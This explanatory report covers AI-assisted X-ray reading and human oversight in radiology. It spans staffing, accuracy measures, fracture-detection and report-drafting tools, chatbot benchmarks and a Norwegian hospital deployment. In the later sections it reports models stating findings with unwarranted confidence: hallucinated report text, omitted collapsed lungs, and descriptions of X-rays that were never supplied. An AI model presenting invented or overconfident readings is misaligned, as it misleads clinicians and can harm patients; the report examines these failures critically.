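# AI-assisted X-ray reading and human oversight in radiology departments

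## Who takes, reads and reports an X-ray?

AI-assisted X-ray reading is the use of software to analyse X-ray images and point out signs of injury or disease to the people who interpret them. Hospitals use it on X-rays of the bones, chest and breast (mammograms). The software can mark a suspected fracture or a shadow on the lung, move an urgent image up the queue, or draft the written report. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* collected figures from the head of every radiology department in the UK. It found that 75% of departments used AI of some kind and 58% used it to help interpret images, including scans other than X-rays.

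Nearly everywhere, a health professional still has to interpret the image. Human oversight means the arrangements that let this person understand, check, correct or stop the software's output. Its value depends a good deal on who the person is and when they look.

A radiographer, called a radiologic technologist or technician in some countries, takes the X-ray. A radiologist is a doctor who specialises in interpreting medical images. When a patient is injured, someone other than the radiographer or radiologist is often the first to act on the image.

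### A suspected wrist fracture

Suppose a woman falls on her outstretched hand and goes to an urgent care centre in England. In the usual pathway described by NICE (the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service on treatments and technologies), a nurse, advanced clinical practitioner or doctor first examines her wrist and requests an X-ray. This person is the referring clinician, or referrer.

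A radiographer then positions her hand, takes the images and checks that they are good enough to read. The radiographer is the first professional able to spot a visible fracture and in some hospitals, but not all, passes on an opinion with the images. A nurse practitioner or emergency doctor views the images on a screen in the urgent care centre and decides whether the woman needs advice, a splint, surgery or another scan. A normal-looking X-ray does not always rule out a fracture. If clinicians suspect a fracture of the scaphoid, a small bone at the base of the thumb, NICE recommends that they consider MRI as the first scan.

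Often a radiologist or a reporting radiographer (a radiographer with extra training and the authority to write definitive reports) opens the same images only after all this. They then write the definitive report, the formal interpretation that enters the patient's record and that treatment relies on. The urgent care staff have to call the woman back if the report describes a fracture they missed.

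NICE recommends that the definitive report be ready before the patient leaves, which departments call hot reporting. Cold reporting happens after the patient has left. Clinical experts told NICE that hot reporting is not always possible and that delays range from days to weeks. According to NICE's committee papers, *Artificial intelligence software to help detect fractures* (2024), the experts also said that most centres report X-rays in the order they arrive. An X-ray showing a serious fracture can therefore wait behind earlier ones that show no injury.

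According to NHS England's *Diagnostic Imaging Dataset Statistical Release* (2026), the typical X-ray in March 2026 took place on the day it was requested, but the median wait for the report was one day. Only 39% of X-rays were reported on the day of the examination, compared with 94% of ultrasound scans. Chest X-rays took longer, with a median wait of two days and 28% reported on the same day. The figures cover emergency patients, people on wards and people referred by their family doctor together. They also record dates, not hours, and a same-day report can arrive after the patient has left. They therefore don't show how many injured patients went home without a report.

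Treatment goes ahead without waiting for a radiologist's report, because a broken wrist needs support that evening whether or not a radiologist is on duty. Some X-rays never get a radiology report. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Standards for interpretation and reporting of imaging investigations* (2025) allows a hospital to leave the interpretation to the referrer, such as an orthopaedic surgeon, who must then write it in the patient's notes.

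### How the radiographer's role differs between countries

In the United States, a radiographer's formal role is limited to producing the image and providing the information that goes with it. The *Code of Ethics* of the American Registry of Radiologic Technologists (ARRT), which applies to ARRT-registered radiographers, places interpretation and diagnosis outside the profession's scope of practice. Similarly, under the Wisconsin Radiography Examining Board's *Scope of Practice*, radiographers produce images for a licensed independent practitioner to interpret.

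British radiographers have been flagging abnormal images for at least 30 years. The older method is the red dot, a mark that the radiographer adds to any image that looks abnormal. It is quick but ambiguous. The referrer cannot tell from a dot what the radiographer saw, a single dot can mask a second abnormality, and where the scheme is voluntary, a missing dot may only mean that the radiographer did not take part. The Society of Radiographers, the profession's UK body and trade union, argues for a written comment instead in *Radiographer Preliminary Clinical Evaluation* (2024). This comment, the preliminary evaluation, is the radiographer's first opinion, which the referrer receives at the time of imaging and before the definitive report.

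The Society still regards an immediate definitive report as the best care and presents the preliminary evaluation as a stopgap for departments that cannot provide one. It says that a radiographer who writes a preliminary evaluation is assisting with the clinical evaluation required by UK radiation law, which someone else makes. The Society considers the evidence strong that radiographers can do this safely with regular training, audit and feedback, but concedes that there is little direct evidence on whether patients fare better.

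Reporting radiographers interpret X-rays and write the final reports. *Reporting radiographers in Europe survey* (Pedersen, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) covered 345 of them in 15 countries, and 94% of those who answered the question wrote and signed their own reports without a radiologist's check. Most reported on bones and joints, and far fewer on chests. In the UK, 81% said that they alone were legally responsible for the report, compared with 34% elsewhere, where another 34% shared responsibility with a doctor. The researchers recruited through social media, and 71% of respondents worked in the UK and 19% in Denmark, so the results represent those two countries better than Europe as a whole. In some of the other countries, national law leaves radiographers little room to report.

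People who see the same software mark on a wrist X-ray can differ widely in what they are allowed to do about it. A reporting radiographer in England can confirm the mark and sign the report. A radiographer in Wisconsin who agrees with the mark can alert a doctor but has no authority to make the diagnosis. The Royal College of Radiologists wants UK reports to have a named human author who reviews and approves anything AI has contributed and takes responsibility for the whole report.

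### Workload, staffing and missed fractures

X-rays are by far the most common imaging test in England. NHS England provisionally counted 23.4 million X-rays among 50.8 million imaging tests between April 2025 and March 2026, or about 64,000 X-rays a day.

The people who report X-rays are in short supply. The Royal College of Radiologists puts the UK's shortage of consultant radiologists at 32%, or 2,313 full-time posts, and expects it to reach 40% by 2030 if trends continue. Within England, the shortage ranges from 22% in London to 43% in the North East. The College, which represents radiologists and campaigns for more of them, measures the shortage against the number it judges necessary for safe care, not by counting vacant posts. The UK also has fewer radiologists relative to its population than the European Union, with 10.3 per 100,000 people compared with 12.7.

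Plain X-rays also compete with more complex scans for radiologists' time. The number of complex scans such as CT and MRI, almost all of which are reported by radiologists, rose by 9% in England in a year, while the UK's consultant workforce grew by 4.3%. A CT scan can take far longer to report than a plain X-ray. In 2024/25, more than a million examinations were not reported within the 28-day target, and over half of those were simpler types, a group that includes plain X-rays.

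Radiographers are scarce too, though the figures are less reliable. In the United States, the American Society of Radiologic Technologists (ASRT, 2025) found that 15.6% of radiography posts were vacant and under active recruitment, down from 18.1% in 2023. Only 475 of the 18,419 managers it approached completed the survey, so the drop may not mean much. In England, Digital Health's *NICE recommends use of AI to detect broken bones on X-rays* (2024) gave older vacancy rates of 15% for radiographers and 12.5% for radiologists.

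Missed fractures are reportedly the most common diagnostic error in emergency departments. NICE cites research in which clinicians missed a fracture on the X-ray, or diagnosed it late, in around 3% to 10% of cases. These errors can leave the patient with pain, nerve damage or a longer recovery. NICE's papers attribute them partly to inexperienced readers and partly to interruptions, poor screens and night shifts.

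Fracture software is meant to fill this gap. When NICE backed four such products in draft guidance in October 2024, its director of healthtech, Mark Chapman, cited both the vacancies and the risk that staff under pressure might miss fractures. A tool could help with one of these problems and not the other. It might help a tired emergency doctor spot a fracture but save the radiologist no time, because the radiologist still has to write the definitive report. In the College's census, 13% of departments using AI to help interpret images said that it had reduced their workload, 15% said that it had increased it, and the rest noticed no change.

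### Measuring a tool's accuracy

Sensitivity is the share of patients with a fracture (or whatever else the tool looks for) whose X-ray a reader or tool marks as abnormal. Specificity is the share of patients without one whose X-ray the reader or tool marks as normal. A missed fracture is a false negative, and a healthy bone marked as fractured is a false positive.

If a tool with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90% checks 1,000 patients with injured wrists, 200 of whom have a fracture, it marks 190 of the fractures (95%) and misses 10. It correctly passes 720 of the 800 unbroken wrists (90%) and raises a false alarm on the other 80. The same tool could then check a different 1,000 patients, of whom only 20 have a fracture.

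| | 200 fractures in 1,000 patients | 20 fractures in 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Fractures found | 190 | 19 |
| Fractures missed (false negatives) | 10 | 1 |
| False alarms (false positives) | 80 | 98 |
| Unbroken wrists correctly passed | 720 | 882 |
| Share of positive results that are right | 190 of 270 (70%) | 19 of 117 (16%) |
| Share of negative results that are right | 720 of 730 (98.6%) | 882 of 883 (99.9%) |

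The last two rows give the positive and negative predictive values, which a clinician can use to judge how likely a fracture is, given the tool's result. A mark is right about seven times in ten in the first group but wrong about five times in six in the second. The tool is the same, but the second group has more unbroken wrists that can produce false alarms and fewer fractures to find.

The first column is close to ordinary practice. In a French study among NICE's papers, Bousson and colleagues took consecutive patients and found 326 fractures in 1,500 images, or 21.7%. Many accuracy studies include a higher proportion of fractures. In several that NICE relied on, about half of the patients had a fracture because the researchers had chosen the cases that way. With 500 fractures in 1,000 patients, the tool in the table would be right in 90% of its positive results, which is higher than any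 urgent care centre should expect.

The table also assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the patients change, which won't be quite true in real hospitals. The same product will probably have a lower sensitivity at a clinic that sees mostly hairline cracks than at one that sees displaced breaks. To measure these figures, a panel of experienced radiologists usually decides which patients truly had a fracture. But in three of the 16 studies that NICE's assessors reviewed, the panel based its decisions partly on the software's own results, which could make the software look more accurate than it is.

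Sensitivity and specificity also depend on a threshold setting. The software scores each suspected finding and marks those that score above the threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. Suppose a lower threshold raised the tool's sensitivity to 98% and cut its specificity to 80%. Among the first 1,000 patients, it would then miss 4 fractures instead of 10 and raise 160 false alarms instead of 80. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a missed fracture does and what happens to the people with false alarms, which these figures don't measure.

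These counts describe the software alone. A human reader might or might not catch the 10 missed fractures and dismiss the 80 false alarms. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of examining the evidence oneself. It leads to errors of omission, in which the reader misses a fracture that the tool did not mark, and errors of commission, in which the reader accepts a false mark.

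Missed fractures and false marks put different demands on the reader. In the first group, 10 of the 730 unmarked images contain a missed fracture, so a reader who checks them all will find the software right 72 times for each time it is wrong. In the second group, only one of the 883 unmarked images contains a missed fracture. False marks are much easier to come across, and the difficulty in the second group is to keep rejecting them, 98 out of 117 marks, without also rejecting one of the 19 real ones.

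## What does the software do, and where does it enter the reading?

Most X-ray software does one of two jobs. A detection tool searches an image for a fixed list of findings, such as fractures, and marks where it detects them. A drafting tool writes a report for a radiologist to edit and sign. The two tools make different kinds of mistakes, so a person checking them has to look for different things.

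### How a detection tool marks a fracture

BoneView, from the French company Gleamer, detects fractures and a few other bone and joint problems. A tool like this is a neural network, a program containing millions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it on X-rays labeled to show where the fractures are, rather than writing rules for what a fracture looks like. The network makes a prediction for each image, and a separate procedure compares the prediction with the label and adjusts the numbers to make later predictions more accurate. After many rounds, the network responds strongly to patterns that usually accompany a fracture, such as a step in the outline of a bone.

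In a 2023 summary filed with the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, Gleamer reported that it had trained BoneView on 44,649 X-ray examinations. A later version was trained on 500,000 X-rays from 22 radiology departments, according to *Artificial intelligence-guided distal radius fracture detection on plain radiographs*, a study from a hospital that uses BoneView.

The trained network gives each suspected finding in a new image a score, and a threshold turns the score into a result. *Assessment of a deep-learning system for fracture detection in musculoskeletal radiographs* describes another fracture detector, in which several networks score the same X-ray and the system averages their scores. An average at or above the threshold counts as a fracture. The developers set a separate threshold for each part of the body, aiming to catch 92.5% of fractures. The system also estimates the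 probability of a fracture at each pixel and draws boxes around the areas where that probability is high. The developers chose boxes because doctors told them they were more useful than the raw probability map.

BoneView uses two thresholds. According to Grand Challenge's *BoneView*, a catalogue entry based on Gleamer's own information, a score above 90% produces a solid box and the label "positive", while a score between 50% and 90% produces a dotted box and the label "doubt". A lower score produces no box, and an examination without boxes is labelled "negative".

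The X-ray machine or the hospital's image archive sends the images to BoneView automatically. One to ten minutes later, the software returns a copy with the boxes drawn on it and, if the hospital wants one, a summary of the whole examination. It doesn't alter the original, so a reader can study the clean image before or after opening the marked copy.

The percentage is a score and not the chance that the bone is broken. Gleamer's test on adults, in the summary filed with the FDA, gave a sensitivity of 92.8% and a specificity of 81.1% when any box counted as a positive result. When only solid boxes counted, sensitivity was 84.1% and specificity 93.2%. Among 1,000 injured patients, 200 of whom have a fracture, those figures would produce roughly these results:

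| BoneView's result | Patients with a fracture | Patients without a fracture | Share with a fracture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid box | 168 | 54 | 76% |
| Dotted box only | 18 | 97 | 16% |
| No box | 14 | 649 | 2% |

Only about one in six patients with a dotted box would have a fracture, even though the score behind the box is at least 50%. A reader who treats the dotted box as "probably broken" will therefore be wrong most of the time, but ignoring dotted boxes would mean missing 18 fractures that the software had marked.

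Chest X-ray software often shows a heatmap, a coloured patch over the area that contributed most to its score. Heatmaps can be a poor guide to where the disease is. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) cites a study of chest X-rays in which some heatmap methods scored between 0.02 and 0.16 for locating disease, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

A detection tool checks only for the findings on its list. Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a commercial chest tool, checks for ten findings, including collapsed lung and enlarged heart but not misplaced catheters or bone lesions. A negative result from such a tool means that none of the listed findings scored above the threshold, so the X-ray can still be abnormal.

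The kind of patient matters too. Gleamer intends BoneView for people aged two and over. *Developing an artificial intelligence tool for detecting fractures of child abuse* describes a trial on 16 infants, typically two months old, with 75 fractures in total. BoneView found 46.1% of the fractures. Many were already healing, and the software could process only 306 of the 367 images. According to the summary filed with the FDA, BoneView returns "not available" for images it detects as outside its intended use, but a department can't count on that to catch every unsuitable patient.

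### How a drafting tool writes a report

Drafting tools are usually vision-language models, which combine a network that processes images with one that produces text. Northwestern Medicine, a group of 12 hospitals in the Chicago area, built its own and put it into routine use. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025) explain how it works in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*.

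The software places the new X-ray and one earlier X-ray of the same patient side by side in a square picture. An image encoder converts the picture into a long series of numbers that represent its visual features. A text decoder, which is a small language model, receives these numbers along with the type of X-ray, the reason for it, the time since the earlier X-ray and the name of the radiologist. It then writes the report piece by piece, picking a likely continuation of the text so far. The draft is typically ready in three seconds, and the radiologist can open it as a template in the usual dictation software.

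The model learned from the hospital group's past X-rays and their reports. Because it learned from whole reports, it can describe far more than ten findings. Commercial products take similar inputs. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), written by the model's developer, describes drafting reports from images, earlier examinations and clinical details.

This way of writing produces errors that detection tools don't make. Eun Kyoung Hong, a chest radiologist at Stanford, calls any statement in a report a hallucination if it has no basis in what the model received, such as a comparison with an earlier scan that never took place. In the Radiological Society of North America's article *AI and Chest X-Rays*, Hong estimates that 15–20% of generated reports contain hallucinations or unsupported statements.

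One reason a model may report a finding that isn't on the X-ray is that its own text influences what it writes next. *AI system curbs hallucinations in automated chest X-ray reports* (Page, 2026) gives an example from research at the University at Buffalo. An enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs often occur together in heart failure, so they usually appear together in the reports used to train the model. After writing "enlarged heart", the model may add fluid in the lungs even if the lungs on this X-ray are clear. The Buffalo researchers check for this by hiding the relevant part of the image. If the model still predicts the finding, the prediction probably came from patterns in the text and not from the X-ray.

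A reader can check a false box on a wrist X-ray in a few seconds because it marks one spot. A false sentence about the lungs is harder to catch because it may not give an exact location and sits among correct sentences written in the same confident medical prose. Omissions are even harder to notice. The draft may not mention a broken rib, or may include a stock phrase describing the area as normal. The Northwestern team also used the drafts to flag urgent, unexpected cases of pneumothorax (air around the lung that can make it collapse), and the system caught 24 of 33. In the other nine, it wrote that there was no significant pneumothorax, although the radiologists themselves had called eight of those nine small, suspected or uncertain.

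Some products produce report text without a vision-language model. Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026) tested one such system, built on Lunit's detector, at Changi General Hospital in Singapore (*Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*). The system shows each finding as a tag, which the radiologist accepts or rejects, and puts the accepted findings into a template. It can't make up text of its own, but the detector can still mark findings that aren't there and miss ones that are. Radiologists must type in anything that isn't on the detector's list.

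### Where the tool enters the reading

The same detection software can sort a queue of X-rays in one hospital and check finished reports in another. The stage at which a hospital uses it affects how much of the image a person still examines without help.

| Position | What the software does | What the person still examines afresh |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting the worklist | Moves suspicious images up the queue | The whole image, often knowing that the software flagged it |
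| Second look | Checks the image after a person has read it | The whole image at first, then only the disagreements |
| Marks during reading | Shows boxes or heatmaps alongside the image | The whole image, but with the software's result in view |
| First draft | Writes a report for editing | The whole image if the reader is thorough; at worst, only what the draft mentions |
| Ruling out normals | Declares some images normal | Only the images that the software has not ruled out |

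**Sorting the worklist** changes when a radiologist reads an image, but the radiologist still interprets it. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes a simulation in which sorting cut the average delay for critical chest X-rays from 11.2 to 2.7 days. In another simulation, sorting cut the wait for a pneumothorax report from 80 to 36 minutes, but the longest waits could grow unless the hospital capped them. If the software misses an urgent finding, that X-ray may wait behind the flagged ones.

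SimonMed (2026), an American chain of imaging centres, reports a larger gain from its own data on 510,000 bone and joint X-rays. Between 2022 and 2025, the average time to report an X-ray showing a fracture fell from about two days to under eight hours. Reports on X-rays without fractures got faster too. Reordering a queue can't shorten the wait for everyone in it, so something else must also have improved.

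**A second look** keeps the human reading most independent, because the person reaches an opinion before seeing the software's result. In one breast screening programme covered by the same review, two people read each mammogram as usual. If neither saw a reason to call the woman back but the software flagged the image, another reader decided. This found between 0.7 and 1.6 extra cancers per 1,000 women, with very few additional recalls. It doesn't save any reading time, and the flagged cases add some.

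Gleamer intends American clinicians to use BoneView as a "concurrent reading aid", looking at the image and the software's boxes in the same sitting. For the woman with the injured wrist, the marked copy could reach the screen in the urgent care centre long before a radiologist opens the images. The first person to see the result would then be an emergency doctor, a nurse practitioner or a radiographer, as in Norwegian hospitals where radiographers act on BoneView's result.

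When the software writes **a first draft** of the report, the radiologist starts with a complete interpretation and looks for reasons to change it, instead of looking at the X-ray first and then writing, as they normally would. To check the draft fully, the radiologist has to compare every sentence with the image and then search the image for anything the draft left out. That search is much the same work as reading the X-ray without a draft.

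**Ruling out normal images** saves the most labour because some images may get no human reading. A milder version keeps one human reader for every image. In a simulation on more than 280,000 mammograms, a second person read only the cases where the software disagreed with the first reader. This removed up to 87% of second readings while maintaining screening performance.

One product can fill more than one of these positions. Grand Challenge lists BoneView for use before, during and after the human reading, and the Singapore system both sorted the queue and filled in the report. Sorting also gives radiologists information before they read an image. If they know that flagged X-rays come first, an image's place at the top of the list suggests that something is wrong with it.

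### How good the drafts are without editing

Radiologists often accept AI-written chest reports about as readily as human ones, but they want to change more of them. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable* covers a study by Eui Jin Hwang and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital, published in September 2025. Seven chest radiologists judged reports written by radiologists and by KARA-CXR, a model trained on 8.8 million chest X-ray reports. They found 88.4% of the AI reports and 89.2% of the radiologists' reports acceptable as written or with minor changes. When they allowed no changes, the figures fell to 66.8% and 75.7%.

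The AI and radiologists' reports were accepted at similar rates but contained different kinds of error. The AI reports picked up 81.2% of X-rays with an abnormality that needed attention, compared with 59.4% for the radiologists' reports. But the AI reports' specificity was lower, at 81% compared with 93.6%. If 200 of 1,000 patients had such an abnormality, the AI reports would identify 162 of them and raise 152 false alarms, while the radiologists' reports would identify 119 and raise 51. Most of the radiologists in the study thought the AI reports were not yet reliable enough to replace their own.

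In other comparisons, the software did slightly worse than radiologists. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, includes a large chest X-ray study in which readers accepted 70.5% of AI reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports. They judged that 18.5% of the AI reports and 17.8% of the radiologists' had missed something.

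Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, tested their own model, MAIRA-X. In *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting*, Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues had nine radiologists review reports on 600 X-rays without knowing which ones the AI had written. The reviewers found critical errors in 4.6% of the AI reports and 3.0% of the originals. The researchers call these rates comparable, and with 600 X-rays the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, using the AI reports uncorrected would mean 16 more reports with critical errors in every 1,000.

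These figures come from individual products and don't carry over to others. Hong also compared four generative models and found that, depending on the model, 28% to 67% of the reports were acceptable and 5% to 55% contained hallucinations. A hospital that buys "AI drafting" based on published results for one model could get a different model that produces hallucinations in about half of its reports.

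A model can also perform differently after local training. SimonMed adjusted a chest X-ray model using 150,000 of its own examinations, and the model's sensitivity for lung nodules rose from 62.6% to 80.8%, while its specificity fell slightly.

The most favourable figures come from a developer, Mosaic Clinical Technologies. Its *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency*, published in November 2026, covers 237,905 X-ray and CT examinations that radiologists had already reported without AI. The company says that on chest X-rays its models found 43% more cases of the ten conditions it tested than the original reports had, and that radiologists confirmed the additions. The review panels examined only cases in which the AI's draft, the original report or both included a finding, so the comparison does not count disease that both missed. The models are investigational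 and do not yet have FDA authorisation.

### What general-purpose models can and cannot read

People also upload X-rays to general-purpose chatbots, whose scores on difficult radiology cases have risen quickly. Ashoka University in India released Radiology's Last Exam, a test of such cases, in September 2025. Radiologists got 83% right and the best model about 30%. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Singh, 2025) reported 51% for Google's new model and 45% for trainee radiologists.

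The second version of the exam, from summer 2026, also tests whether a model declines to answer when it is likely to be wrong. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes the scoring, in which a confident right answer earns full points, a confident wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. On 200 cases, radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000. The best of 16 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro came close to the radiologists. Much of the remaining gap therefore comes from confident wrong answers, and several models would have scored much better by declining to answer more often.

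A later test used harder cases and gave worse results. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, collected 32 real cases, most of them orthopaedic X-rays, and chose each because it had a feature likely to mislead a model. They gave the cases to the public versions of seven chatbots. The best two, Microsoft's Copilot and the Indian model Sarvam 105B, each passed eight. Claude Fable 5 passed seven and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol passed five. A pass often required a sensible treatment plan as well as a correct reading, so the scores understate how often the models read the image correctly.

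The models tended to make the same mistakes. On one hip X-ray, all seven missed the same second fracture, and a common error was stopping at the first finding. A clinician who asks a second chatbot to check the first may therefore get the same mistake twice. Newer models have come out since both tests, and scores rose quickly in 2025, so these results may already be out of date.

High scores can also come from models that make little use of the image. In *Mirage*, a Stanford study, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of late 2025 questions about images that the researchers had never supplied. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time, which the team calls the mirage effect. The team also asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times to describe and diagnose a missing chest X-ray. "Normal" was among the most common answers, and sometimes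 the model responded that there was no image, but diagnoses of disease together outnumbered both. If an upload fails without warning, a patient or clinician could receive a plausible report not based on any image.

The Stanford team then trained a small language model on the questions and answers from a large chest X-ray test, without the images. On new questions from the same test, it beat all the leading models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned patterns in how the questions were written, so a high score on such a test is weak evidence that a model can read an X-ray.

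Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested this more directly on eight systems that anyone can download. They kept the question the same but swapped in an X-ray from a patient for whom the right answer was the opposite. One medical model answered yes to every question. Four systems used the image but still repeated about half of their previously correct answers after the swap. In a separate set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50%, equivalent to guessing, and 73%. Unlike some models, Google's Gemma refused to answer any question about a finding when the researchers supplied no X-ray.

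An average score can also hide total failure on one disease. In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), three downloadable models found none of 432 confirmed cases of pneumothorax (collapsed lung), including the 144 largest, and rejected the diagnosis with high confidence. Another model, Lingshu, classified 77% of cases correctly when the researchers added an equal number of X-rays without a pneumothorax. A draft report from one of the three failing models might read well but omit a collapsed lung.

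### How much time drafts save

The best evidence from routine care shows a modest time saving. At Northwestern, Huang and colleagues compared 11,980 X-rays reported with a draft with the same number reported by the same radiologists before they had the tool. The average time per X-ray fell from 189 to 160 seconds, or 15.5%. Over 100 X-rays, that would save about 49 minutes. Colleagues who reviewed 800 of the reports without knowing which had started as drafts found no difference in accuracy. Radiologists who didn't use the tool showed no similar change in speed over the period, so a general speed-up is unlikely to explain the saving. But this wasn't a randomised trial, and radiologists could choose when to open a draft, so they may have used the tool more on X-rays where they expected it to help.

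The radiologists also made about 31 word changes per 100 words in the typical chest draft, and 63 in drafts for other parts of the body. Hong warns that correcting a poor draft can take at least as much effort as writing a report from scratch.

Other studies found bigger time savings, but their results are harder to trust. The systematic review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* includes a study in which drafts cut the reading time for chest X-rays from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds, but one of that study's authors worked for the developer. Mosaic reports a 31% efficiency gain on X-rays, based on its own research.

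In Singapore, Sridharan and colleagues found that the median reporting time fell from two minutes to 32 seconds when radiologists used the software, and to 12 seconds for normal chest X-rays. Eight radiologists first reported 1,054 X-rays without help, then reported the same ones with the software at least four weeks later. Because the session with the software always came second, the radiologists may have remembered some cases. Different computer systems also timed the two sessions. The study didn't test whether the faster reports were as accurate. Radiologists deleted at least one of the software's findings in 46.7% of cases but added one of their own in only 3.1%. The software may have missed very little, or the radiologists, working quickly through its list of suggestions, may have looked less carefully for anything that wasn't on it.

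Detection marks save less time than drafts, and sometimes none. The same systematic review describes a study of 18,680 chest X-rays in which a detection tool shortened the average reading from 14.8 to 13.3 seconds. All of the gain came from X-rays the software marked as normal, and reading took as long as before when it marked a finding. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection and sorting tools can even slow reading down, because radiologists have to work out which marks are real.

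Drafting has spread well beyond small trials. According to Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Mosaic Reporting Passes 100,000 Daily Radiology Reports*, the company's models had drafted findings for nearly 8 million examinations, including CT scans, by 22 October 2026. They were drafting findings for more than 37,000 more each day at a large American radiology practice, still under a research protocol and with a radiologist reviewing each draft.

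## What happens when radiographers act on the software's result?

Radiographers at Vestre Viken, a public hospital trust in southern Norway, use BoneView's result to help decide whether an injured patient can go home. The trust serves about 500,000 people and introduced the software at its four hospitals and one smaller unit between August and December 2023. This was the first large-scale use of commercial AI in Norwegian health care, and the country's Directorate of Health commissioned researchers to follow the project from purchase to daily use. *Implementing a Commercial AI Fracture Detection Tool in Health Care* (Severinsen, Silsand and colleagues, 2026) draws on 65 interviews and on observation of meetings and radiographers at work.

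### The old pathway and the new one

Before the change, patients went back to the emergency room after their X-ray and waited for a radiologist to assess it. The details differed between hospitals, but the wait often lasted several hours. For 50% to 60% of patients, the X-ray showed no injury.

Now the images go to a cloud service in Belgium, which returns BoneView's result in one to five minutes. The radiographer looks at the images and the result, then directs the patient.

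| BoneView's result | Share of examinations | Where the patient goes |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 54% | Home |
| Doubtful | 7% | Waits for a radiologist, as before |
| Positive | 39% | Orthopaedics |

The shares are averages for November 2023 to March 2025, calculated from the trust's monthly figures in Helsedirektoratet's workshop slides, *Velkommen til workshop om validering og testing av KI-løsninger for klinisk bruk* (2025).

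A radiologist still reads every X-ray the next day, including those of patients who have already gone home. The slides specify a report on the first working day, so someone who goes home on a Friday evening may have to wait until Monday. The trust chose fractures as its first use of AI because it considered the risk low. If BoneView missed a fracture, the radiologist would find it the next day and the hospital would call the patient back.

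BoneView is certified only to support decisions, not to make them by itself. But when the result is negative, the radiographer is the only person at the hospital who checks it before the patient leaves. The radiologist reads the X-ray later and can correct a mistake only after the patient has gone.

### Testing the software on local patients

BoneView had a CE mark, which it needed to be sold in the European Union or Norway. Clinicians at Vestre Viken didn't think the mark and the company's documents were enough to show that the software would work on their patients. The trust therefore tested it on about 1,600 examinations at Bærum Hospital and about 300 more at its other hospitals.

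According to the slides, the Bærum test had three parts. The first used 634 past examinations covering all bones and joints, the second used 462 consecutive past examinations, and the third followed 502 new ones as they came in. In the first part, BoneView had a sensitivity of 90.7% and a specificity of 91.7%, compared with 92.6% and 97.1% for the radiologists. BoneView missed slightly more injuries than the radiologists but raised nearly three times as many false alarms.

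The negative predictive value matters most for a pathway that sends people home. It was 93.8% for BoneView and 95.0% for the radiologists, so about one in 16 of BoneView's negative results was wrong, compared with one in 20 of the radiologists'. Severinsen and colleagues report that BoneView also found some fractures that radiologists had missed. BoneView had trouble telling old fractures from new ones, and it was less accurate in children and older adults.

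How a hospital runs such a test can affect the result. The same slides describe a test of BoneView in central Norway, which at first gave a sensitivity of 88.8% and a specificity of 83.8%. Radiologists then went through the cases in which the software disagreed with the reference reading and corrected or removed some of them. The figures rose to 92.7% and 89.9%. Some of the corrections were probably justified, since the reference reading can be wrong. But a review of disagreements alone misses cases where the software and the reference reading made the same mistake.

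Local testing was still worthwhile because it won over clinicians who had not trusted the product. But it only measured how often BoneView was wrong, not how radiographers would respond to its errors.

### What patients and radiologists gained

Severinsen and colleagues report that in the first six months, 1,500 patients went straight home, emergency departments had 15 fewer consultations a day, and patients saved about 55 days of waiting in total. The period may have been shorter than six months, because the Norwegian Centre for E-health Research's *Vestre Viken improves the patient pathway for approximately 39,000 patients annually* gave the same 55 days and 15 consultations when the last sites started using the software in December 2023, three and a half months after the first. Fifteen consultations a day for three and a half months would also come to roughly 1,500.

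A year later, Line Tveiten, a radiographer at the trust, gave larger totals in a conference talk. AuntMinnie's *AI improves clinical workflows in European hospital system* reports that radiographers had by then discharged 8,500 of 35,000 patients, saving 250 days of waiting and 6,000 consultations with emergency doctors.

If a day here means 24 hours, each patient sent home saved 53 minutes on the early figures and 42 minutes on the later ones. That is a useful gain, but much less than the several hours patients often waited before. The 8,500 patients sent home are also fewer than half of those who would have had a negative result at the usual rate of 54%. Some of the others stayed because an emergency doctor had asked to see them. The totals don't show how many of the people sent home later turned out to have a fracture.

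Radiologists saved no reading time because they still read every X-ray. Freeing up their time had been the trust's main aim, and Tveiten said, "We anticipated a reduction of the reading time." The radiologists did gain some control over when they read, because they could leave most fracture images until the next day and spend the evening on urgent or complicated cases.

The Norwegian Centre for E-health Research's *Five Years That Transformed Patient Flow* points out that the imaging department bore most of the cost and work, while emergency departments and patients got most of the benefit. An imaging department that judged the software by its own budget might well stop using it.

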